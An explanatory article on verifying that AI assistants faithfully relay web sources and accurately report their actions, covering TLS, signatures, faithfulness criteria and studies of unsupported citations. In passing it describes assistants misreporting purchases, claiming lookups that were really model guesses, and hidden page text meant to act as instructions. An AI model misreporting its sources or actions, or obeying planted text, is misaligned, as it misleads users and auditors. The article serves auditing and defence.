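# Verifying that AI intermediaries faithfully relay what they claim to show

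## How AI assistants stand between users and sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks using a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it. Many assistants can now search the web and read pages and documents, and some can place orders. An assistant that does this is an intermediary between the user and a source, meaning the page, document, service or person whose content it claims to present. Often the user never sees the source. The user, or an auditor working on behalf of many users, therefore needs a way to check that the assistant's account matches the source and that the assistant accurately reports what it did.

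People already rely on AI intermediaries a good deal for reading but very little for buying. In a survey of 5,119 people for *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide within a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

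In an invented example, a traveller asks an assistant whether a fare is refundable and tells it to buy the ticket. The terms on the airline's page allow a refund until 24 hours before departure, less a 40 euro fee. The assistant answers "fully refundable" and buys the ticket. The error costs the traveller 40 euros if they cancel a week ahead, or the whole fare if they fall ill on the morning of the flight.

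### The path of one request

The traveller types the request into an interface, meaning the app or web page, which sends it to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The model then either searches the web or answers from what it retained in training, which may include a refund rule that is years old. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825. Standing instructions, which the provider writes and the user does not normally see, explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts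 for which it searched fell from 634 to 478.

A model that does search first turns the request into queries. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so much of the wording is lost, possibly including the word "refundable". Problems can also start with the request itself. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that when Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, many of them misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask.

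The answer begins at its source, the airline's page, which may be out of date or badly worded. The airline could also practise cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to some visitors, such as AI agents, and another to everyone else.

The page then travels over the web from the airline to the assistant's servers. TLS, the encryption behind https, prevents outsiders on the network from altering it. TLS does not protect against firms that handle the traffic with permission, such as a company that delivers the airline's pages from its own machines. A fault at such a company could send out an old copy of the page, or a dishonest employee could alter it.

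The retrieval tool is the search engine and page reader that the assistant calls. It determines which pages the model can read, and the choice is narrower than on an ordinary search engine. Amani and colleagues counted an average of about 14 results per query on ChatGPT and about 5 on DeepSeek. Each platform's engine also favoured particular sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The traveller's assistant could therefore read a forum post about refunds instead of the airline's own terms. A page reader may also return a month-old copy of a page or omit the airline's fee table. An operator with a commercial interest could rank a partner's page first.

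The retrieved text then goes to the model provider's servers, which pass it to the model along with the standing instructions. Whoever runs these servers can read and change anything that passes through them. An engineer may accidentally set a length limit that cuts off the bottom of the page, where refund terms tend to be. A company could also deliberately instruct the model to favour an airline that pays commission, or run a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. A reseller of model access, which passes requests to a provider and charges for the service, can do the same.

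The model writes the answer in new sentences instead of copying the page, so it can drop the 24-hour limit and the fee, or add a rule that belongs to a different fare. Amani and colleagues found no source among the pages the search had returned for more than 15% of the claims in answers. Both the provider and outsiders can deliberately interfere at this link. For instance, someone may place text in a web page in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction.

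The interface that displays the result may shorten the answer, hide the links behind a small icon or label a button "Confirm" without listing the terms. The links are also less useful than they look. Depending on the platform and setting, 14% to 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were based on pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. A traveller who opens the link beside "fully refundable" may find nothing there about refunds, even though the assistant read a page about them.

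The last link is the user, who may skim or misremember. Many users do not look at the source. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents said they used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is roughly four in nine of those users.

In the fare example, information passes along the chain twice more. The model sends the order to the airline through a tool, which creates new chances to pick the wrong date or fare class. The airline then sends back a confirmation, which the assistant summarises. The statement "I have bought your refundable ticket" is therefore again an intermediary's account of a source, in this case the airline's confirmation.

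Users can't easily check any of this because the words on the screen are the same whichever step failed. A false "fully refundable" could come from an error on the airline's page, an old saved copy, a page about a more expensive fare or a loose paraphrase of the right page. Each needs a different fix, and the cryptographic tools that engineers would try first help with only some of them.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

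A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces hashes of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who stored the hash of the airline's page on Monday can therefore tell on Friday whether a copy is identical to Monday's page. The comparison doesn't show how much a change matters, since a corrected comma and a deleted refund clause both produce a mismatch.

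A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and the message *m* (usually its hash) to compute the signature *s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*). Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*) is true, which it is only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

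Requiring an exact match causes practical difficulty even without AI. Servers that forward web messages are allowed to reorder or merge some of their parts, which breaks a signature over the raw bytes even though the meaning has not changed. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) lets the signer choose which parts of a message to cover and sets rules for putting those parts into a standard form before signing. That works for small, predictable changes. But an assistant's summary is a different text, and no such rule can turn "fully refundable" back into the airline's paragraph about 24 hours and 40 euros. If the airline signed its page, the signature could still be used to verify the page, but not the summary.

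A public key does not show who owns it, so a certificate is needed to link the key to an owner. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. Browsers and phones come with a list of authorities that they accept, and the arrangement depends on those authorities. In 2011 a security breach at one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, led to fraudulent certificates that attackers used to intercept traffic. Even a properly issued certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain name, so someone who owns a domain that closely resembles the airline's can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

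A nonce is a number, normally long and random, that a party uses only once. It guards against replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. If the traveller's phone sends the airline a nonce, the airline can sign its current refund terms together with that number. The phone can then reject a recording of last year's signed terms as stale, because it will not contain the nonce.

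### What the padlock vouches for

TLS combines all four. *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC Editor, 2026), the notice for the current standard, gives the aim as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. When a browser opens an https page, it sends the server a nonce and its half of a key exchange, which lets two parties arrive at a shared secret without transmitting it. The server replies with its own nonce, its own half, its certificate and a signature over a hash of the exchange so far. The browser checks that an accepted authority issued the certificate, that the certificate carries the domain name in the address bar, and that the signature matches the certificate's key. Both sides then derive the same secret keys, which they use to encrypt each later message and attach a check value, so that the recipient can detect any alteration.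 The padlock in many browsers means these checks succeeded. Normally only the server proves its identity this way, and the user logs in afterwards by other means.

Backman and colleagues point out that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single TLS connection, while the path from a user to an application may consist of several independent ones. Their examples are a gateway that ends the encryption in front of the application and an appliance that inspects traffic on the user's side.

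An assistant splits the path in the same way. One TLS connection runs from the traveller's phone to the assistant's server and uses a certificate that names the assistant's company. A second runs from the retrieval tool to the airline, and only this one uses the airline's certificate. Between the two connections, the page is unencrypted in the memory of machines the traveller cannot inspect. The padlock on the phone therefore authenticates only the assistant's server. The traveller can read a false statement about the fare even when both connections work perfectly.

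Security engineers call a party in this position a man in the middle. It holds a separate connection to each side and can read or change what passes between them. In the classic attack, it poses as the airline to the traveller and as the traveller to the airline. Certificates exist largely to stop this, because the attacker does not have the private key that matches the airline's certificate. TLS does not flag an assistant, because the traveller chose to connect to it and it presents a valid certificate in its own name. Such intermediaries existed before AI. In 2013 it emerged that Nokia's Xpress Browser was decrypting its users' HTTPS traffic on Nokia's servers, which gave the company access to the plain text. A proxy of that sort can pass the page on word for word, and comparing its copy with the original would expose any change. An assistant that summarises always changes the words, as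 its users want, so a change alone is not evidence of a fault.

Whoever controls the server between a user and a source can ordinarily read and alter everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from its operator. It can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. To get this statement, the user's device sends a nonce (a value used only once). The processor signs the nonce together with a hash of the loaded program, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code outsiders have examined. The user then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, but no longer has to rely on the operator's claim about what is running.

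A trusted execution environment (TEE) can show which code ran. This is very useful for a retrieval tool, because people can examine its code to see whether it passes pages on unaltered, but it is less useful for a language model. A TEE could show the traveller that the provider ran the advertised model rather than a cheaper one, but that model could still read the airline's terms and wrongly answer "fully refundable".

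## What faithful relaying means

An assistant can relay a source badly in several ways, and each can happen without the others. Suppose a source *S*, such as the airline, serves a document *d*. The assistant receives *d′*, which should be identical to *d* but may not be. It then shows the user an account *y* and performs an action *a* if the user asked for one. The relay is faithful if it meets six conditions.

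| Condition | Requirement | How it could fail for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | *d′* came from *S* | The page came from a site that imitates the airline's |
| Integrity | *d′* = *d* | The page reader dropped the fee table |
| Currency | *d* is not outdated when the user relies on *y* | The airline changed its terms last week |
| Support | Every claim that *y* attributes to *S* follows from *d′* | The answer is "fully refundable", but the page sets a deadline and a fee |
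| Balance | *y* omits nothing in *d′* that would change what the user concludes or does | The answer gives the deadline and omits the fee |
| Truthful report | The action that *y* describes is *a* | The assistant reports buying a flexible ticket but bought a basic one |

A valid signature from the airline would establish both authenticity and integrity, so people often use "authenticity" to mean both. Support and balance are harder to define because they concern meaning.

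*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely applicable test for support. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The checker first rewrites *s* so that it makes sense on its own. In the paper's example, a system answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old", and the full statement is that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. This passes the test against a passage that gives only his date of birth and the album's release date, so support allows some inference. Similarly, if the traveller's flight leaves on Friday evening, "you can cancel until Thursday evening" follows from the 24-hour rule even though the page never mentions Thursday.

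Balance depends on the reader as well as the text, but US defamation law has a workable test for it. Many states have a fair report privilege, which protects people who repeat defamatory statements made in official proceedings. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, an influential summary of the law requires the report to be "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement". The Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege* gives the example of a witness who testifies that she saw the defendant rob a store, then corrects herself thirty minutes later. A journalist who quotes only the first statement would probably lose the protection, even though the quotation is exact.

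### Faithful is different from true

The same privilege separates faithfulness from truth. A journalist who reports testimony accurately keeps the protection even if the witness lied and the journalist knew it. Likewise, if the airline mistakenly promises free refunds on its page, an assistant that passes on the promise has relayed it faithfully.

Relaying a source faithfully is also separate from choosing a good one. An assistant can summarise a personal blog perfectly and still give a poor basis for a medical decision. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separately scored how accurately an assistant's sentence reflected the page it cited, whether that type of page suited the question, and whether the page's purpose fitted the user's need. Citations failed on all three about as often as would be expected by chance if the failures were unrelated.

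An intermediary may not need to believe what it passes on to relay it faithfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a creationist teacher who follows the textbook and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, yet many philosophers think her pupils can come to know it from her. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that an AI system need not understand the truth to give justified outputs, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

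Others think machines differ from teachers in an important way. Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people get from conversational AI fit neither the usual account of testimony nor that of reading an instrument. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. An auditor can test the six conditions without resolving this dispute, because the conditions concern only how *d*, *d′*, *y* and *a* relate to one another. Sparrow's argument is relevant to deciding who is responsible for a failure.

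### Hard cases

Suppose the airline's page reads: "Tickets are refundable until 24 hours before departure. This does not apply to Light fares." The assistant quotes the first sentence word for word to a traveller who is about to buy a Light fare. The page supports the quote, and a text comparison finds a perfect match. But the account lacks balance because it omits the exception that makes this traveller's ticket non-refundable. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to mark a statement as not fully attributable if it lacked important context, which counts some failures of balance as failures of support. It helps to keep the two separate because one passage can be enough to confirm support, while checking balance requires knowledge of the whole document.

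A translation may share no words with the original, so comparing their wording is useless. The "according to" test still works because it compares meanings, but the checker has to know both languages and sometimes the industry. For example, a German airline might offer a *Gutschrift*, or credit, to passengers who cancel. "Refund" would be a natural translation, but the original wouldn't support it if the airline gives only a voucher for a later flight.

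Some pages have no single *d*. An airline may show free cancellation to members of its loyalty scheme and a 40 euro fee to everyone else. If the assistant visits without logging in, it can receive exactly what the airline sent and still give a member the wrong terms. The condition *d′* = *d* must therefore specify the visitor and time for *d*, and the version that matters is the one that applies to the user. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft proposal for internet engineers, would have sources sign the query, the response, the time, a nonce and the identity of the AI agent together. That signature could prove what the airline told this assistant on Monday, but not that it would have told the traveller the same.

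Sources can also conflict. If the airline gives the fee as 40 euros and the booking site gives it as 60, one document supports "the fee is 40 euros" and the other contradicts it. Balance then has to cover everything the assistant received, so a faithful account would give both figures and name the company behind each. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a common failure here "smoothing". A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. A checker that gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether a citation supports the claim can easily pass a smoothed one.

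An assistant that summarizes a summary must name the right source. If it reads a travel blog's digest of the airline's terms and writes "according to the airline", it fails on authenticity even if every word happens to be right, because *d′* did not come from the airline. "According to the blog" may be faithful. Errors also build up along the chain. If each summary preserves a given claim 90% of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, two summaries in a row preserve it 81% of the time. Some philosophers hold that a person at the end of a chain of testimony can know something only if the person at its start knew it in some other way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists objections. It is safer for a checker to compare each summary with the original document, since a summary that perfectly matches the previous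 one would repeat its mistakes.

In the fare example, "fully refundable" plainly fails on support. "Refundable until 24 hours before departure" passes but leaves out the 40 euro fee. Whether this omission breaks balance depends on the ticket price, since the fee is two thirds of a 60 euro fare but less than 5% of a 900 euro one. An assistant often can't tell which details will matter to a user, so it should normally mention a fee that takes only a few words to state.

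A Canadian case closely resembles this example. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, but the link did not make the answer faithful. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages and saw no reason customers should have to double-check one part of the airline's website against another. The chatbot was the airline's own, so the tribunal could treat both statements as Air Canada's. An independent assistant that made the same mistake would raise a different legal question, since the airline would not have published the wrong answer.

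### Semantic laundering

Assistants can call tools other than a page reader, such as a database query or another language model. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software treats the results of both as observations of the world. A language model's guess can then be taken as fact because a tool returned it.

Their definition relies on warrant, the chain of observations and valid inferences that supports a statement. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted statement passes through a tool or other interface and the system treats the output as strongly warranted, even though no step added an observation or a validated rule of inference. For example, the traveller's assistant might call a tool named "fare rules" that is really a second model answering from memory. The tool returns "fully refundable", the software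 records this as a tool result, and the assistant tells the traveller that it looked up the terms.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose that software should label tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of something outside the system. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, and the system should never count these as observations. A language model that approves another model's answer is also a generator, so its approval would add no justification for that answer.

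The argument is sound as a warning about labels, but it proves less than its formal presentation suggests. The theorem assumes that the software accepts any tool result as an observation and lets model output affect how much the system trusts a statement. From these assumptions, it follows almost immediately that the system can end up using model output as support for other model output. The paper doesn't measure how often this misleads anyone. It also claims that a better model cannot fix the problem, but Marchal and colleagues' view of reliability gives some reason to doubt that. If independent tests showed that the fare tool was right 99 times in 100, its answer would be good evidence, though the assistant should still not present it as the airline's own text. The observer label also has limits, because a web reader can accurately record a page's wording even when that wording is false.

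### Does checking defeat the purpose?

Even with clear conditions, there is an argument that ordinary users gain nothing by testing them:

1. A user should rely on the account only after checking it against the source.
2. Checking the account requires reading the source.
3. The user asked the assistant in order to avoid reading the source.
4. Therefore a user who checks saves nothing, and a user who saves time has not checked.

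If reading the source takes effort *R*, asking the assistant takes *A* and checking the answer takes *V*, the user saves *R* − *A* − *V*. The argument is, in effect, that checking the answer takes at least as much effort as reading the source (*V* ≥ *R*).

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj makes a similar argument about lawyers, who have a duty not to mislead the court. The more efficient AI makes their work, the more they need to check its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

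Some philosophers would reject the opening premise. Non-reductionists about testimony hold that people may believe what they are told, such as a stranger's directions to a hotel, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Neither position requires a listener to confirm each statement separately. But a traveller who is entitled to believe an answer can still lose the fare if it is wrong, so it is worth asking whether there is a practical way to check.

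One reply is that checking can cost less than producing the answer. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a response to Yuvaraj on a Canadian legal site, points out that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and that editing a draft is faster than writing one. A model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, helps to show how much cheaper checking has to be. A worker who delegates a task to AI checks the result and redoes the task whenever the check finds an error. Let *p* be the AI's success rate, *φ* the share of its errors that the worker catches, and *C* the cost of doing the task by hand. If the AI itself costs nothing, delegation saves effort whenever

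*V* < *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*) × *φ*).

In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker caught every AI error, the success rate would rise from 75% to about 91%, and using the AI would save effort as long as checking took less than 65% of the effort of doing the task. With no checking, the success rate would fall to 65%. The worker has to catch about 38% of the AI's errors to match the 75% achieved by hand. These figures assume that the worker never rejects a correct answer. They also find that a small difference in checking ability can move a rational worker from careful checking to none, because people who check poorly gain little from it.

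For an assistant's answers, this reply assumes that the user can find the relevant passage quickly. That is reasonable for support if the assistant quotes the sentence it relied on. Software can check authenticity and integrity without anyone reading the page, but a valid signature on a page does not cover a summary of it. The argument is strongest for balance, because a quotation cannot show what the assistant left out. A lawyer who commented on the Slaw article made this point about legal research, and added that ruling out a made-up case can take a long time because there is nothing to find.

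Two papers cast doubt on whether checking will get easier fast enough. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better model lets one person produce many more plausible results, while someone must still check each one separately. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as generating results becomes increasingly easier than checking them, people will be pushed towards using AI without checks. Both concerns are serious for the total amount of checking that society needs. But a user with a single answer compares the effort of checking it (*V*) with the effort of reading the source (*R*). Easier generation changes neither, so these concerns do not show that *V* exceeds *R*.

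Another reply is to check a random sample of answers. If an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, 59 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 1%, this takes 299 checks. One audit can serve many users. The method assumes that the sample resembles the answers people will rely on later, that the assistant has not changed in the meantime, and that the checker notices errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so a more accurate assistant can be harder to check. At the 5% error rate, a checker who notices only half the errors would need 119 checks instead of 59. Sampling also can't show whether the particular answer on the traveller's screen is correct, so it is better suited to low-stakes questions, such as a museum's opening hours, than to buying an expensive ticket.

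Users can also delegate the checking to another person, a company or a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone must then verify the delegated check, and so on until the work reaches a human reviewer with limited time. Philosophers raise the same difficulty about testimony, since if Bill confirms that Alice is honest, someone has to vouch for Bill. Delegation therefore assumes that the checker is easier to trust than the assistant. A short program that many people have examined can be easier to trust, and so can a reviewer with a tested record. A second copy of the same model is less likely to be, because self-checking cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes. The same paper argues that even if an automatic check were perfect,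 a person would still need to accept responsibility for using the answer in high-stakes work.

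## How far AI answers depart from their sources

AI assistants now rarely invent sources, but they often misreport real ones. In studies since October 2025, failure rates ranged from 11% of the claims in Google's search summaries to 93% of the main conclusions in one research agent's reports. The researchers counted different things and applied different standards, so these figures are not directly comparable.

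### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests that used human raters, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions the assistant had added.

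The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The sourcing question mainly tested support, since the journalists had to check whether the assistant's source backed up its claims, but it also caught answers that named no source. The context question comes close to testing balance, but the journalists judged what a non-expert reader would need to know, which may be more than the source contained. Accuracy mostly concerns truth, so an assistant could fail on it by faithfully repeating a source's mistake.

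Gemini raised the averages. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. It had significant sourcing issues in 72%, compared with 15% to 24% for the others. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues falls from 45% to about 34%, and the rate of significant sourcing issues falls from 31% to about 18%.

Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information. Gemini also did not mention that the programme was satire, and it added words to a line it quoted.

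How often answers had problems also depended on the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Two features of the study's design may have affected the results. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this instruction, and it could have caused sourcing errors where the broadcaster had published little on the subject. The journalists were also judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, which may have made them stricter but probably also made them better at spotting mistakes.

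A newer British test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had milder results. The fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, which is a failure of currency. Several also described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which is a failure of balance if the source gave the regional differences. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate, but the answers show that both problems persisted beyond the models of 2025.

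### Claims and the pages they cite

Other researchers split answers into single claims and use a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this for the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of these produced a summary. They extracted 98,020 claims and had Grok 4.1 Fast compare each with the text of every page the summary cited.

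The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims (7.0% of the total) appeared nowhere in the pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. One summary described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Xu and colleagues call the largest group "omitted", meaning that the sources omit the claim, not that the summary left out something from the sources. Their study therefore tests whether the sources support the summary's claims, and provides almost no evidence about whether the summary reflects the sources in a balanced way.

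The 7.0% may be slightly too high because the researchers did not collect pages from social media sites such as YouTube and Reddit. They would have marked a correct claim from a YouTube video as unsupported unless another cited page repeated it. The judging seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and found the other two too generous. However, the searches were probably easier than average, because about half concerned sport, where many answers are a date, a score or a name.

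Assistants do much worse on long research reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions. A program extracted each cited sentence, downloaded the cited page, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of cited claims that the pages supported was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicks on a citation will therefore usually reach a relevant page, and may take this as confirmation of a claim that the page does not support.

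Some of the measured failures may come from the method:

- For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not state whether the fact check used the same cut, and they did not test its effect. If it did, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page.
- A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not meant to attribute to that page.
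- The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time. A sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could therefore fail against both.

These rules applied to every model, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 39% and 77%. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models and scored 761,495 citations on a five-level scale of fidelity. In 30.6% of cases, the citing sentence seriously distorted the source or had no basis in it. This failure rate falls between those of the other two studies, and it ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Few citations fell between fully supported and not supported at all.

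The models that reported their sources most accurately did not always choose the best sources. Claude Haiku cited unsuitable types of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question, 30.1% of the time. GPT-5 did so 8.0% of the time, but misreported its sources in 42.3% of citations. Differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in quality, and Seo and colleagues suspect that the providers' search systems are a major cause.

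Which of an answer's citations a checker looks at also affects how many failures the checker finds. In September 2026, Amani and colleagues traced claims from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to their sources. Of the claims that had some support, only 30% to 46% got it from the citation directly after them. For the rest, the support came from another citation in the answer or from a page that the assistant had found but not cited. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues, who compared each claim with all the cited pages, found fewer failures than Onweller and colleagues, who used one page at a time.

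Unsupported claims also tend to be less accurate. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when Amani and colleagues found no support in any page from the search.

### The effect of search depth

Onweller and colleagues found that two models gave less well-supported answers when they were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. The limits ranged from 2 to 150 calls per report. The table shows the share of cited claims that the judge found supported.

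| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, but the statements the models attached to them were less accurate. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, since a model that combines more passages has more chances to mix them up.

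*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers studied three open-source research systems in which AI agents divide the work. Some agents summarise or extract passages from pages, others turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, so they could identify the step at which an error first appeared.

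Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while agents that combined material made mistakes in 17% to 93%. These figures include lost or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 31% of those errors were unsupported statements. The agents also ran on different models, so the difficulty of combining documents may not be the only reason for the gap in error rates.

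Onweller and colleagues' method could also account for part of the decline. A model that reads more pages is likely to write more sentences that draw on several of them, and such sentences can fail when a judge sees only one page. Repeating the test with a judge who sees all of a sentence's cited pages together would show how much of the decline remains.

Some evidence also suggests that using more sources does not generally make reports worse. Singha Roy and colleagues compared the number of documents reports cited with how much they overstated their conclusions. The correlation was 0.37 across systems, but only 0.03 between reports by the same system. Each system chose how much to cite, so this is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment that sets the limit on sources.

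A narrow search seems sensible for a narrow question. A traveller who wants to know whether a fare is refundable needs the airline's terms for that fare. If the assistant merges those terms with material from a dozen travel sites, it has more chances to confuse one fare with another.

When a task requires many sources, keeping their original wording helps. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use uncited information. These two changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their citations supported, without making the reports worse in other respects.

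### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Checks of single citations can miss smoothing, in which a conclusion goes further than the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy and colleagues measured it in October 2026 with a score from 1 to 5, which they calculate in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the main conclusions of a report, usually four to eight of them, along with any qualifications.
2. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion. Another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
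3. A model groups the findings by topic, so that evidence for and against the same point appears together.
4. The model GPT-5 decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to this evidence.

The score depends on how much the conclusion has to change. Suppose a report on ten airlines concludes that "budget airlines refund tickets cancelled a day ahead". If all ten do, the sentence can stand and the score is 1. If there is one minor exception, the report should add it, and the score is 2. If the conclusion needs an important change, for instance because the airlines refund only flexible fares, the score is 3. If about half the airlines give refunds, the conclusion should be mixed, and the score is 4. If the documents do not show that any of the airlines give refunds, the report needs a different conclusion, and the score is 5.

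Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The table gives their results for the largest set, which contains 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Average score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
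| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

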